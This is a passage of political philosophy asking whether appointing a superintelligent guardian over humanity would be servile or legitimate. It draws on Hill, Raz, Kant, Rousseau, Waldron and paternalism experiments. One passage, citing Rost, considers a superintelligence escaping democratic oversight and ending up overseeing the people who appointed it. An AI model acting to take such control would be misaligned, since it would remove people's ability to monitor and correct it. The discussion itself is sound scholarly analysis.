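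Nothing in the record suggests that Wackenheim felt contempt for himself. By his own account he had been lonely and unemployed, and the shows gave him companions, 20,000 francs a month and real ambitions for the first time in his life. He didn't come to regret the shows either. Five years after the first ban, he still wanted to perform and took his complaint about the ban to the UN committee.

The reading about others of one's kind fits Wackenheim's case better. Frydman argued that letting his consent decide the matter would put one man's benefit above the need to prevent the humiliation of an entire community. A national association of people of short stature had protested that everyone would object if the audience were throwing an animal. The actress Mimie Mathy, who has dwarfism, had also condemned the shows.

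That is evidence of real offence, but it is harder to say how much of the insult came from Wackenheim. The customers threw him, and the company wrote the advertisements. The argument also puts a burden on members of a minority that others don't carry. If a tall stuntman lets people throw him for money, nobody thinks he has degraded tall men.

A German ruling of 1981 went further, because it did not depend on any organized group feeling humiliated. The Federal Administrative Court upheld the refusal of a licence for a peep show, where men put coins in a slot to watch a naked woman perform from separate booths. The court accepted that displaying a naked body does not in itself violate human dignity, but it objected that the men could see the woman while she could not see them, and that the coin mechanism sold the sight of her like goods from a vending machine. Her consent made no difference,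 because the court regarded dignity as an objective value that the individual can't validly give up.

Fourteen years later, Frydman told the French judges that erotic and even pornographic shows, however crude, do not strictly speaking offend human dignity. He also observed that a century earlier people would have been more shocked by erotic shows than by fairground displays of people with unusual bodies, and that the opposite was now true. He called dignity an absolute concept, but a few pages later he conceded that ideas of what offends it change with the times, which is awkward for anyone who wants dignity to override consent.

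Both courts found that other people were treating a person as a thing, and that the person could not license them to do it. Neither found that the person had insulted herself or himself. But if rights against oneself match rights against others, the courts' position implies that Wackenheim can't waive his right against himself any more than against the customers, so by joining in he would wrong himself as well. Many people who approve of the ban would find that a harsh judgment of him. Their discomfort is some reason to doubt that the right was unwaivable, and to base the ban on what the shows did to others.

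### The reply that the ban was the insult

Wackenheim told the UN committee that there was no work for dwarfs in France, that dignity consists in having a job, and that the ban was itself an affront to his dignity. Fun Production gave up the shows after the ruling, which left him without work. Frydman thought the argument morally embarrassing but not decisive. He added, in Wackenheim's favour, that the Interior Minister, whose circular had encouraged the bans, could hardly offer him a job in the police because they had a minimum height.

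Taken literally, the claim about jobs is too broad, since some jobs are degrading, but Wackenheim's complaint doesn't depend on it. He and the state disagreed about whether something demeaned him, and the state's opinion prevailed because his didn't count. *“Dwarf Tossing”, Human Dignity and Individual Agency* presents the case as a sign of a deep tension between dignity-centred and agency-centred conceptions of human rights, and stresses that Wackenheim himself challenged the ban.

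The insult account helps to explain why he had a point. France gave the committee two justifications for the ban. The first was that it recognised his right to respect for his own dignity and made sure that others honoured it. The second was that his material interests should not prevail over the community he belonged to. On the first justification, the state was acting for his good because it thought him a bad judge of his own standing, which is close to what Quong calls paternalism. The second makes no claim about his judgment. He might still lose his job, as people do when the authorities close a polluting factory, but without being told that he didn't know when he was being degraded.

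The UN Human Rights Committee did not choose between these justifications. It rejected most of his claims on procedural grounds and considered only whether the ban was discriminatory. It decided the ban was not, because people with dwarfism were the only people customers could throw. It accepted the state's appeal to dignity as part of public order, and acknowledged that authorities might ban other activities on similar grounds. France won, but the committee never ruled on whether a man can demean himself by willingly doing something he doesn't find demeaning.

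People who would forbid humanity to appoint a guardian because they think asking for one is beneath human dignity can be answered with Wackenheim's reply. They would be overruling billions of competent adults about what is beneath those adults. Opponents can instead object on behalf of the people the guardian would govern without their consent, and that objection doesn't depend on the dignity of the guardian's supporters.

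## When asking for a guardian demeans the person who asks

Nora and her neighbour Joan signed identical forms, but only Nora's reason for signing was demeaning. To judge a request for a guardian, we therefore have to look at the reasons for it. This takes some care, because many reasons sound humble without being degrading. "I don't understand money," for example, is easily confused with "I have no business deciding."

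### Hill's three servile characters

The American philosopher Thomas Hill drew the distinction that matters most here. In *Servility and self-respect*, an essay from 1973, Hill (1991) opens by noting that servility seems as much a vice as arrogance, but a servile person may sacrifice only her own interests, so it is unclear what anyone has to complain about.

He describes three characters. Uncle Tom is a black man who steps aside for white men and doesn't complain when a less qualified white man takes over his job. The Self-Deprecator says nothing when people take advantage of him, and shrinks away when they ask for his opinion, as if it couldn't matter. The Deferential Wife buys the clothes her husband prefers and moves to a new city for his job, treating her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. She is happy and proud to serve him, and she doesn't defer to him in some matters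 in exchange for his deference in others.

Hill's Self-Deprecator may be right that he is a poor worker. His mistake is to conclude that he has therefore lost the ordinary rights that other people have. Hill (2012), in *Self-respect reconsidered*, describes the fault as a failure to appreciate one's equal basic rights as a human being. It can come from not knowing that one is an equal, or from valuing that status less than one should. Nobody has to earn the status, so being bad at things can't take it away.

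This gives a two-part test of whether a person understands that she has the same moral standing as everyone else and, if she does, whether she values that standing enough to act accordingly. *Self-Respect Paternalism* (Midtgaard 2022) restates the test and takes from Hill the motives that count against someone who knows her rights but acts as if she were worth less: "laziness, timidity, or desire for some minor advantage". A mother who gives up her evenings for her child out of love passes the test if she knows she is entitled to them. So does a man who grovels to keep his family out of danger.

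Hill, unlike Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt, thinks it absurd to say that people can literally violate their own rights. He thinks servility is wrong roughly because someone who respects morality must also respect the place it gives her, which is the same place it gives everyone else. He also came to think that his account doesn't cover every lack of self-respect. Someone may understand her rights and still fail to respect herself because she has no special merit. That is sad, but it isn't servility, so Nora can despair of her arithmetic and ask Helen to do the accounts without demeaning herself in Hill's sense.

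### Following a better judge

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained, chiefly in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), why deference needn't be suspect, though Hill's characters can make any deference look that way. On Raz's "service conception," authorities exist to serve the people under them by helping them do what they already have reason to do.

Suppose Nora wants to cook a Chinese dinner and has never tried. A friend who is an expert offers to direct her, an example close to one of Raz's own. Raz makes three claims about such cases:

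- The friend should base his instructions on reasons that already apply to Nora, such as her wish to give her guests a good meal. He shouldn't base them on his wish to use up his ginger.
- He has authority over her cooking if she is likely to act on those reasons better by following his instructions than by working things out herself. Raz calls this the normal justification of authority.
- His instructions replace her own weighing of the reasons instead of being one more thing to weigh. If he says three minutes and she would have guessed fifteen, she shouldn't settle on nine, because averaging lets her mistake back in.

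Nora uses her reason when she follows him, because she has judged that he knows more and that he is cooking for her guests. Neither judgment implies that she matters less than he does.

On Raz's view, authority also varies by person and subject. A government may have authority over most people about which drugs are safe, but not over an expert pharmacologist. In later work he added that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. Choosing a husband is a plausible example.

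We still need a way to tell Raz's sensible follower from the Deferential Wife, since both do as someone else says. Garnett's *Ghost-Written Lives* distinguishes deferring to a person's judgment from deferring to her will. Suppose a doctor recommends medicine X to a patient, who then sees an email on her screen revealing that she has a grudge against him and thinks medicine Y would be best. If he is deferring to her expertise, he will take Y. The Deferential Wife, in his place, would take X. Her husband doesn't help her see which guests would be good company, and if he had wanted other guests, she would have had just as strong a reason to invite them. Garnett points out that a robber's victim is in a similar position, since she too must do whatever someone else wants because he wants it.

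A would-be ward can ask herself whether she would still obey the guardian if she found out that it wanted something other than what it judged best for her. If she would, she is offering it more obedience than Raz's account could justify. But someone who trusts a superintelligence's judgment and someone who simply submits to it might differ only in how they would respond to that discovery, and if they never make it, they could behave identically for a lifetime.

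Garnett adds that a person who freely chooses a life of deference can still have a less autonomous life as a result, because another person's wishes then determine much of what she does. So a freely made request for a guardian can be troubling even when it isn't servile. But this doesn't show that every ward's life is less autonomous, since Garnett is discussing deference to someone's will. He leaves open which kinds of deference to someone's judgment also threaten autonomy.

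### Kant on the convenience of guardians

Immanuel Kant wrote about people who prefer to have guardians two centuries before Hill and Raz. His 1784 essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* defines enlightenment as emergence from "self-incurred immaturity". For Kant, immaturity is the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance, and it is self-incurred if its cause is a lack of courage and resolution, not a lack of understanding.

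Kant blames laziness and cowardice for people's dependence on guardians. "It is so convenient to be immature!" he writes. Someone with a book to understand things for him, a spiritual adviser to be his conscience and a doctor to choose his diet need not think as long as he can pay. Guardians make matters worse by keeping people on leading-strings, the reins once used to hold up toddlers, and warning them how dangerous it would be to walk alone. Kant says that the danger isn't so great and that people would learn to walk after a few falls, but one fall frightens most of them off. After years of this, a person really can't use his own understanding, because nobody ever let him try.

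Anyone who wants to appoint a guardian because people are incapable should worry that earlier guardianship may have made them so. But Kant's optimism that people will learn to walk after a few falls doesn't fit every danger. People who want a superintelligent guardian often have engineered diseases or nuclear war in mind, and humanity may not recover from those.

Kant doesn't object to obedience as such. An officer must carry out his orders, a citizen must pay his taxes and a clergyman must teach what his church teaches. Each may still publish his criticisms as a scholar addressing the reading public, and enlightenment requires only this freedom. Kant praises Frederick the Great, the Prussian king, as the only ruler who says, "Argue as much as you like and about whatever you like, but obey!" So wards who obeyed a guardian while openly disputing its decisions would keep what Kant cares about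 most.

Kant does object to contracts that end the arguing. He asks whether a church synod could bind itself by oath to an unalterable set of doctrines, and so secure a permanent guardianship over its members and, through them, the people. He answers that such a contract is "absolutely null and void", even if the supreme power, the imperial parliament and the most solemn peace treaties ratify it. One age can't prevent the next from correcting its errors. Doing so, he says, would be a crime against human nature, whose purpose lies in such progress, and later generations may dismiss the agreement.

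Kant's test for a law is whether a people could impose it on itself, and a monarch may not impose a law that fails this test. A fixed religious order might pass for a specified short period, until people found something better, if everyone remained free to criticize it in print. A fixed constitution that nobody may publicly question fails, even if it is meant to last only one lifetime. Kant applies a similar rule to individuals, who may postpone their own enlightenment for a while but may not renounce it, even for themselves alone.

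Kant was thinking mainly of religion, and a guardian that controlled only missiles would be very different from the synod he discussed. Under his rule, a ward may still let someone else decide for now, but a promise never again to ask whether that person should decide is void.

### Five reasons for wanting a guardian

We can use Hill's test, Raz's defence and Kant's warning to examine the reasons people might give for authorizing a guardian. Five are common enough to treat separately.

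People might ask for a guardian because they lack knowledge. A guardian that understood proteins or climate far better than we do would be to us roughly what the expert cook is to Nora. Asking for its help implies that we are ignorant of certain things, which is true of everyone, and Kant doesn't call immaturity self-incurred when its cause is a lack of understanding. Ignorance justifies handing over the subjects we are ignorant about, but the danger is that we exaggerate how much we don't know. *Countering Servility through Pride and Humility* (2021) describes servility as paying too much attention to one's limitations while being unwilling or unable to own one's strengths. Someone who reasons from "I don't understand proteins" to "I can't judge how my town should spend its money" is making this mistake.

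A second reason for asking is weakness of will, which is why Nora asks Helen to hide the carton. Nora admits a fault by asking, but she also trusts her own judgment about smoking enough to want it enforced against her. Countries that keep missing their own emissions targets could ask a guardian to enforce them for the same reason. Kant's lazy man is also weak-willed, but unlike Nora he wants someone else to judge for him. The countries' request would be more doubtful if the guardian also set the targets.

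Asking for a guardian is least demeaning when people ask because they have failed to coordinate. Suppose Nora wants another hour of daylight after work. She could open the workshop at seven all summer instead of eight, but her suppliers would still come at eight, and her friends would still be at work when she finished. If everyone's clock moves on the same night, she gets her hour. This is why Cornell thinks daylight saving insults nobody.

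Every skipper on a lake may know that the boats are overfishing, but a skipper who stops alone just leaves more fish for the rest, so they need someone to enforce a quota. Their request does imply that they can't rely on one another, which isn't flattering, but it applies to all of them equally and concerns their situation more than their minds. The enforcer doesn't have to be wiser than they are, so a people that asks for a superintelligence to solve a coordination problem ought to be able to explain why an inspector and a fine wouldn't be enough.

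The fourth reason is the wish for ease. Whether acting on it is demeaning depends on what people give up and what they get in return. Someone who pays an accountant so that she can spend her weekends sailing hasn't demeaned herself, because she has decided what her time is for. Kant would still ask whether she is putting off the effort or renouncing it, and Hill's phrase about a minor advantage raises the question of how much she gains in return. Handing over one's vote, one's children's schooling and one's medical decisions to avoid some tedious evenings suggests that one doesn't value having a say in them. People are most likely to act on this reason without announcing it, since each person can stop thinking about such things without a collective decision.

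The last of the five reasons, and the only one that is demeaning in itself, is the belief that one's judgment doesn't deserve to count. The Self-Deprecator asks for a guardian because she thinks she has forfeited the right to do without one. Her reason can sound like the first, but "I'm often wrong about this" is a claim about a person's record, which we can check, while "it isn't for people like me to decide" is a claim about her standing, which no record could support.

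People may not give their real reason for wanting a guardian, or know it. We can compare the reason they give with the powers they hand over. If governments say they need a guardian because they can't coordinate on nuclear weapons, but also give it control of their schools and courts, that reason doesn't explain what they have done, and we should look for another.

An innocent motive does not always prevent a bad message, as with Cornell's park ranger. Voters who are merely tired of politics might approve a guardian in a document with a preamble about humans being unfit to rule, and their grandchildren would read in it a view that most of those voters never held.

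### Whether anyone should step in

Suppose Joan learns that Nora is about to sign everything over because Nora thinks she deserves no say. If Joan hides the form, she overrules Nora's judgment of what demeans her. The French state similarly overruled Wackenheim, a man with dwarfism who wanted to keep letting customers throw him.

Midtgaard defends some interventions of this kind. He uses the term self-respect paternalism for interfering with someone for her own good by helping her to see herself as an equal or act like one. In his example, many women decline to vote because they think men matter more, and legislators make them vote to strengthen their self-respect. He argues that infringing a person's autonomy isn't insulting all things considered if it is necessary to establish or preserve important aspects of her autonomy and has a respectful, egalitarian rationale. He thinks self-respect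 paternalism can meet both conditions, since it aims at a belief in one's own equal worth, which people need in order to be autonomous on some accounts. The legislators are also telling the women that they count as much as anyone.

Midtgaard concedes that some insult remains, because the legislators think they know the women's worth better than the women do and take over a matter that is ordinarily the women's own. He holds that the reasons for finding this respectful outweigh the reasons for finding it insulting. He says the same about interfering with a woman who, after careful reflection, joins a religion that ranks men's interests above women's. She will probably feel insulted, but in his view the interference insults her only if she has good reason to feel that way.

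Midtgaard's argument is open to two objections. First, he infers that an intervention is not insulting because the good it does outweighs the insult. If Joan insults Nora a little for the sake of a larger good, the good may justify her, but it is less clear that it removes the insult. Second, he claims that autonomy requires egalitarian beliefs. Garnett objects to accounts of this type that a false belief about one's worth may be deplorable without making one any less self-governing, and that their defenders need to explain the connection. If Garnett is right, Midtgaard's first condition is much harder to meet, because the intervention may improve Nora's beliefs without making her more autonomous.

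Even if Midtgaard is right, Joan should try talking first, because the infringement has to be necessary. His argument also has an odd consequence for a superintelligent guardian. If its wards asked it to decide everything because they thought themselves unworthy to decide, it might respectfully refuse and make them hold elections.

A guardian would also have to be careful about whom it refused. In *Paternalistic Discrimination*, Midtgaard and Pedersen (2024) describe a dilemma in which groups face different risks and one must choose between protecting people equally and equally respecting their power over their own good. A guardian that refused only the wards it considered servile would protect them more than the others but respect their choices less.

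Pedersen disputes that leaving people alone is the respectful default. In *Respectful Paternalism* (2021), she argues that standing idly by when someone is about to act very imprudently disregards that person's moral worth. Many people accept that we must help a motorcyclist after a crash, but in her doctoral thesis, *The Imprudence Trilemma* (2019), she argues that doing nothing beforehand already expresses indifference to him.

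If so, a people that asked a guardian to stop it from blundering into a nuclear war would be treating its own members as worth saving, which is close to the opposite of servility. But the argument covers only grave imprudence, so it doesn't support a guardian that runs Nora's workshop. Pedersen also limits the duty by the burden on the person who would have to intervene. That limit protects a bystander who would have to dive into a river, but it might give wards very little protection from interference, because a superintelligence could perhaps intervene against every dangerous hobby with almost no burden to itself.

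*Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) contains a partial answer: a state shows no disrespect when it declines to act on detailed information about individuals. Part of the argument is that general laws avoid stigmatizing particular people and keep the state out of an awkward personal relationship with them. A superintelligent guardian could easily govern each ward individually, since it might know her better than her friends do. Its wards would still have some reason to ask it to govern by general rules.

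### If the guardian really is better at everything

Now suppose a guardian has better judgment than any human about everything, and Nora has good evidence of this. If she asks it to decide everything for her, she is correctly asserting the wholesale superiority that Cornell finds insulting when someone claims it for himself.

The stranger who told a woman in the street that she was overweight insulted her, even though the remark was true. But she can say the same thing to her doctor without insulting herself, so it matters who makes the remark and why. *Paternalism at a Distance* goes further and claims that even a state doesn't diminish a citizen's moral status by acting on a justified negative judgment about her reasoning or willpower. If that is right, she can presumably act on such a judgment about herself without diminishing her own status.

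Hill's test supports this. Nora's belief is about ability and doesn't change her standing. Bob, the competent patient who refused a feeding tube, was probably a worse judge of feeding tubes than his doctor, but the decision was still his. A ward could therefore tell the guardian, "You judge better than I do, so decide until I tell you to stop," without demeaning herself. She would demean herself if she concluded that she had no right to tell the guardian to stop, because that doesn't follow from the guardian's better judgment, however good the guardian is.

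Why should Nora keep a power she expects to misuse? If the guardian is better at everything, it is also better at judging when she should dismiss it. By itself, Raz's normal justification seems to favour giving up the right of dismissal along with everything else.

One reply is that Nora's confidence rests on evidence, which can change. Garnett's doctor had excellent judgment but also held a grudge. If Nora promises to disregard whatever she later learns, she can no longer tell whether the guardian she appointed is still working for her.

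Another reply is that some of her decisions settle what matters to her, rather than estimate something a better judge could estimate more accurately. Her choice to keep the workshop and pay her debts slowly was right for her partly because she made it. A superintelligence might predict that choice perfectly, and it would still be hers to make. This is close to Raz's own exception for cases where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well.

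Neither reply shows that Nora would be better off keeping the right. If one foolish dismissal could kill everyone, someone who knows her own worth might give up the right permanently so that her grandchildren survive. She wouldn't be servile by Hill's test, just as a parent who sacrifices her own interests out of love isn't. Kant would still call the contract void, because his objection doesn't depend on the signers' motives.

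## Whether humanity can be the one who consents

Nora gives up her own right when she gives up the power to dismiss her guardian, but a world that voted to do the same would also give up the rights of people who voted no or couldn't vote. Nora did something similar to her brother Paul, who owns half the workshop, when she signed over its accounts without asking him. The people who vote yes can authorize a guardian on humanity's behalf only if they have some right to speak for everyone else.

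Hobbes thought that anyone who joins an assembly tacitly agrees to accept what its majority decides. But people can usually decline to join an assembly, and nobody chose to join humanity.

### A people that gives itself away

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued that if one man can make himself a slave, a whole people can make itself subject to a king. Rousseau gave several replies in *The Social Contract* (1762), and some are stronger than others when the ruler is a superintelligence.

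Rousseau asks what the people would get in return. A man who becomes a slave at least sells himself for his keep, but a king lives off his subjects. To the answer that the king gives them peace, Rousseau replies that prisoners also have peace in dungeons, and that the Greeks in the Cyclops's cave lived quietly while they waited to be eaten. He argues that only someone out of his mind gives himself away for nothing, and that to say this of a nation is "to suppose a people of madmen; and madness creates no right".

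This reply is much weaker when the ruler is a superintelligence, which wouldn't need to live off its wards and might cure their diseases and prevent their wars. People who accepted its rule in exchange for those things might be making a bad bargain, but they wouldn't be mad. The Cyclops is still a fair warning, since the Greeks couldn't tell from the quiet in his cave what he meant to do with them.

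Rousseau's argument about children doesn't depend on what people get in return for their liberty. Even if each adult could give himself away, he could not give away his children, because their liberty belongs to them. Until a child is old enough to decide, her father may accept conditions on her behalf for her safety and welfare, but he may not hand her over irrevocably and without conditions. An arbitrary government would therefore be legitimate only if every generation could accept or reject it, and then, as Rousseau points out, it would no longer be arbitrary. Kant's view that one age may not stop the next from correcting its errors leads to much the same conclusion.

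This allows for some guardians. Parents who placed their children under a guardian until they grew up would be doing roughly what parents do when they choose a school or emigrate, provided that the children could later leave.

Rousseau also denies that a contract can create unlimited authority. If a master may demand everything, he owes the slave nothing, and the slave has no rights against him, because any right the slave had would belong to the master too. Wards who gave a guardian power over everything could not accuse it of breaking the agreement, because the agreement would place no obligations on it.

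Grotius assumed that a people already existed that could give itself to a king, and Rousseau asks how it became a people. Without an earlier agreement, he says, a hundred men who wanted a master would have no right to vote on behalf of ten who didn't. Majority voting is itself a convention, and it "presupposes unanimity, on one occasion at least". The French have something like such a convention in their constitution and their long habit of accepting election results, but humanity as a whole does not. Governments have signed many treaties, but Peruvians have never agreed to accept whatever most of the world's voters decide, and India would have far more votes than Peru. Even countries with a settled constitution sometimes require more than a simple majority for large matters. A Swiss constitutional amendment, for example, needs a majority of the cantons as well as of the voters.

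One can reply that majority rule doesn't need an earlier agreement when people have to share a single policy. Skippers who fish the same lake can have only one quota, and giving each of them an equal vote is a fair way to set it, even if they never agreed on how to vote. By this argument, a world vote could settle questions that countries can't settle separately, such as whether one system should watch for engineered diseases everywhere. It would have no authority over how Peru runs its schools, because Peru and India don't have to share a school policy.

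### Binding ourselves or binding others

Rousseau thought that a people could not bind itself to an unchangeable law, because that would be like a man making a contract with himself. He therefore held that the people may change any law, including the social contract. (Marcus Singer's argument about debts to oneself has the same structure.) Rousseau allowed that a people can make agreements with outsiders, but he thought it could not submit to another sovereign, because submitting would destroy the body that made the agreement. On this view, humanity could not make a guardian sovereign, though it could hire one.

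Constitutions seem to show that a people can bind itself, since most of them make certain laws hard to change. In the United States, an amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Germany's Basic Law forbids amending some principles, including human dignity. A common explanation is that a constitution is a collective Ulysses contract, in which people legislate while they are calm against what they may want when they are frightened or angry. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster helped popularize this comparison in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979).

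Elster later doubted that a society can bind itself the way a person can. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he drew on a remark by the historian Jens Arup Seip that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others. A party that expects to lose the next election has a good reason to give the courts more power over the government, and it will probably call this self-restraint. People who write a constitution also bind later generations. Marit's directive for her manic episodes bound only her, whereas a vote for a guardian would also bind the people who voted no and everyone born afterwards, and the more of them there are, the less the vote resembles her directive.

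The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised an objection in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that would hold even if the same people voted each time. Odysseus and his crew agree about which of his states is the sane one. But people who argue about free speech or abortion disagree in good faith, and a majority that wants to change the law next year has not lost its sanity. Waldron imagines a woman torn between two religious views. She settles on one and gives a friend the key to her library so that she can't go back to the arguments for the other. Later she has doubts and asks for the key. A friend who refuses is taking sides in an argument she is still having with herself, rather than protecting her true will against a lapse.

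Waldron also thinks a court with a bill of rights is unlike the rope that binds Odysseus. The rope holds whatever anybody thinks, but judges have to decide what the rights mean, and they often disagree and vote. People who entrust their rights to a court are letting someone else decide rather than tying their own hands. This is even more true of people who tell a guardian to do whatever is best.

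Waldron's objection has little force against a guardian that only blocked missile launches for seventy-two hours after a warning, because that would be much closer to the rope that tied Ulysses to the mast. It has much more force against a guardian with power over religion, property or the upbringing of children, where a later majority could reasonably reject what an earlier one chose.

### Laws that a majority wants for itself

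Democracies pass many laws for their citizens' own good, and most people don't feel very insulted by seat-belt laws. Cornell explains this by comparing fellow citizens to a married couple who each sometimes know better than the other. If the government is a separate institution that rules over people, it corrects them and they never correct it. But if it is a collection of citizens, a person may sometimes be subject to a paternalistic law that others wanted, and at other times she will help pass one that applies to them.

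Cornell thinks a democratic law may be less objectionable than similar treatment from a friend, because the voters and legislators who adopt a seat-belt law have to wear seat belts themselves. It is also harder to dismiss a large group's opinion than one friend's. If a society that generally respects a man's choices thinks he is making a mistake, he should at least consider that it may be right. Cornell even suggests that rejecting such laws as paternalistic can be a bit paternalistic, since it tells people they may not restrain themselves. He cites Justice Antonin Scalia, who disliked paternalistic laws but wrote in 1996 that it would also be paternalism for the Supreme Court to stop the people of the states from enacting them, unless the Constitution forbade them.

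Gerald Dworkin and Joel Feinberg deny that such laws have to be paternalistic. In a 1983 article, Dworkin discussed a town where most people want fluoride in the water and a minority doesn't. The majority wants fluoride for its own benefit, and the minority gets it only because the town has one water supply. Dworkin thought this could be fair if the majority's interest was important, the burden on the minority was fairly small, and exempting the minority would be very expensive. He added that those who gained should pay the minority's costs, such as the cost of buying other water.

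Feinberg made a similar point in *Harm to Self* (1986). If most of the people under a rule approve of it, and legislators pass it for their sake, its purpose is to help them achieve a collective good, and the effect on the unwilling minority is a by-product. This mattered to Feinberg because he strongly opposed hard paternalism, which overrides a person's voluntary choices for her own good. Arneson (2005) explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg based his opposition on a doctrine of personal sovereignty and accepted interference only when people were harming themselves in a way that was not substantially voluntary. A majority's wish to restrain itself gave him a way to accept some protective laws without weakening that doctrine.

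These arguments answer much of the charge of insult. The majority can say to the dissenters, "We want this for ourselves, and we couldn't find a way to leave you out." But the dissenters still lose control over something, so they have a complaint about fairness instead. Dworkin's conditions are a reasonable way to assess that complaint. A guardian that only detected and stopped engineered diseases might meet them, because the interest is enormous, the daily burden on most people could be small, and exempting a few countries would defeat the purpose. A guardian that ran everything would not meet them, because the burden on the dissenters would be about as large as possible and the majority could not compensate them the way it could buy bottled water for people who object to fluoridation.

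Cornell describes several ways a democracy can lose its excuse. It can claim to know best about practically everything, single out one group, or interfere, even gently, in fundamental matters such as marriage and pregnancy. Its lawmaking can also become so distant and opaque that people no longer see the laws as the work of their fellow citizens. He suggests that a nudge in Stalinist Russia may be more objectionable than a rare strong push in otherwise libertarian Montana.

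### A guardian who is not a fellow citizen

Cornell's defence of democratic paternalism and Rousseau's solution to the problem of authority both depend on who governs whom. In Rousseau's solution, everyone hands over all his rights to the whole community. "Each man, in giving himself to all, gives himself to nobody", because he gains over every other member the same right they gain over him. Members who handed their rights to a superintelligence would gain no right over it in exchange.

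Seat-belt laws are also tolerable mainly because the people who make them live under them, and a guardian would not live under its own rules. Cornell's point about collective opinion applies better to a guardian, since a ward should take it seriously if a guardian with an excellent record thinks she is making a mistake. But Cornell uses that point only to justify limited interference by people who generally respect a person's choices.

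*Paternalism at a Distance* suggests why the lack of reciprocity might not matter. It argues that a claim to be better at running one's life hurts only when it comes from a social peer. A state doesn't drink sugary drinks, so nobody has reason to compare her willpower with the state's. People might likewise mind a superintelligence's superior judgment less than a neighbour's. But the article also warns that governments must reassure people that "we can do better for you" does not conceal "we are better than you". Those who set up a guardian would owe the rest of us the same reassurance, because they are our peers even if the guardian isn't.

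Drivers rarely complain that a speed camera demeans them, although it is not a citizen and never drives. Citizens set the speed limit through their representatives, it applies to all of them, and the camera only enforces it. A guardian would likewise preserve the reciprocity among people if it only enforced laws they had made, but would weaken it if it also made the laws.

People who authorized a superintelligent guardian might be unable to keep control of it. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Central banks and constitutional courts make binding decisions without direct elections, but a legislature can monitor them, judge their results and take back their powers. A superintelligence would understand its voters far better than they understood it, so it might end up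 overseeing them instead. Rost also cites the political philosopher Thomas Christiano, who holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways they can recognize. People might be unable to tell whether a guardian treated them as equals, even if it did.

Rost may overstate how much the governed need to understand. Most voters can't follow monetary policy, and they judge a central bank by inflation and by what other economists say. But this works only if economists outside the bank are about as good as those inside. Wards would have comparable critics of a superintelligent guardian only if there were other superintelligences, and the wards would then have to decide which superintelligence to trust.

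Reciprocity could therefore hold in the vote on whether to keep the guardian and what it may do, since every citizen would have a say and live with the result. It would not extend to the guardian's decisions between votes. The fewer and narrower those decisions are, the more the arrangement resembles the speed camera.

### Yes for others, no for oneself

Dworkin's and Feinberg's defence works only if the majority wants the law for itself. Schroeder, Waytz and Epley (2017), in *Endorsing Help For Others That You Oppose For Yourself*, give some reason to doubt that people would vote for a guardian because they wanted one for themselves. They ran nine experiments on paternalistic help, which restricts the choices of the person who receives it.

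In one of them, 98 Americans judged which of two policies would be more effective in each of five areas, once for themselves and once for the average citizen. One policy in each pair restricted choice, and the other gave people information or let them opt out. The table gives the percentage who picked the restrictive policy.

| Restrictive policy | For myself | For the average citizen |
|---|---|---|
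| Ban on fast-food dishes very high in cholesterol | 25.5 | 44.9 |
| Maximum limits on credit cards | 34.7 | 55.1 |
| Ban on certain guns, with screening of buyers | 33.7 | 55.1 |
| Compulsory retirement saving | 37.8 | 55.1 |
| Stricter requirements for mortgages | 26.5 | 48.0 |

Most participants thought three of these policies were the better choice for the average citizen, but only about a third chose them for themselves. If people voted for what they thought best for the average citizen, a country could pass a law that most of its voters thought they didn't need. Nobody could then defend the law by saying that most voters wanted it for themselves.

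The pattern held in other settings. When 288 employees chose workplace rules, such as a dress code or compulsory vaccination, they picked an average of 1.69 restrictive rules out of six for themselves, 2.33 for an average employee in another division and 3.89 for middle-school children. Schroeder and colleagues conclude that people may treat other adults more like children than they treat themselves.

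The researchers think people choose more paternalism for others than for themselves mainly because they believe others have weaker minds, meaning less self-control and foresight. In the experiment with 98 participants, people rated their own capacity to manage such things at 5.72 out of 7 and the average citizen's at 4.05. But the size of that gap did not reliably predict how much more paternalism a person chose for others, and the researchers accept that other causes must be at work. Some of the choices may not have been paternalistic, since a person who wants to screen other people's gun purchases may be thinking about her own safety.

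None of these experiments mentioned a superintelligence, and almost all the participants were Americans. Still, they suggest that a yes vote could mean either "I need this" or "they need this." A voter who means the first may be demeaning herself, depending on her reasons, while one who means the second is insulting others but not demeaning herself. If most yes voters meant the second, the result could amount to a public statement that human beings can't manage their own affairs, even though few of the people who voted for it believed that about themselves.

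The way a campaign described people would probably matter too. At a museum in Chicago, 518 visitors dropped coins into boxes to decide which charity would get a $1,000 donation meant for poor people in Kenya and Uganda. One charity hands out cash, and the other buys what it thinks people need. When visitors heard that some of the recipients were enterprising and ambitious, 46.3 per cent voted for the cash charity, compared with 37.5 per cent when they heard that some were starving and resigned. The descriptions differed in more than the recipients' abilities, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Still, a campaign for a guardian could use the same kind of language about all of us.

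The timing of a vote may also matter. Americans asked shortly after Thanksgiving dinner thought less of their own self-control than another group asked two days before the holiday, and they rated restrictive anti-obesity policies as more effective for themselves (3.99 out of 7, against 3.50). Their ratings of calorie labels and advertising campaigns were also higher, but the difference was slightly smaller and not significant, so the effect may not be specific to paternalism. If the world voted just after a nuclear accident, people would probably have a similarly low opinion of themselves. It is hard to know whether they would be judging humanity more or less accurately than usual.

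In another experiment, 210 participants read about two refugee families, one that got cash and one that got food and shelter chosen by an aid agency. They rated the family that got goods as less mentally capable (4.58, against 5.13 for the other family). This may be more a reasonable inference than a prejudice, since participants had read that a staff member assessed each family's needs and judged which kind of help would work best. But people under a guardian could easily draw the same inference about one another, and their children might draw it about themselves.

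### What 70 per cent would amount to

Suppose the world votes in July 2026 on whether to appoint a guardian. Only adults can vote, 65 per cent of them do, and 70 per cent of the votes are in favour. Most politicians would call that an overwhelming mandate.

Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses the UN's projections, puts the world population on 1 July 2026 at about 8.30 billion. Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* gives age groups that put about 2.00 billion of them under fifteen. If each year group from fifteen to seventeen is about as large as an average year group just below them, another 0.41 billion people are under eighteen, which leaves about 5.89 billion adults. At 65 per cent turnout, 3.83 billion people vote, and 2.68 billion of them say yes.

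| | People | Share of everyone alive |
|---|---|---|
| Voted yes | 2.7 billion | 32% |
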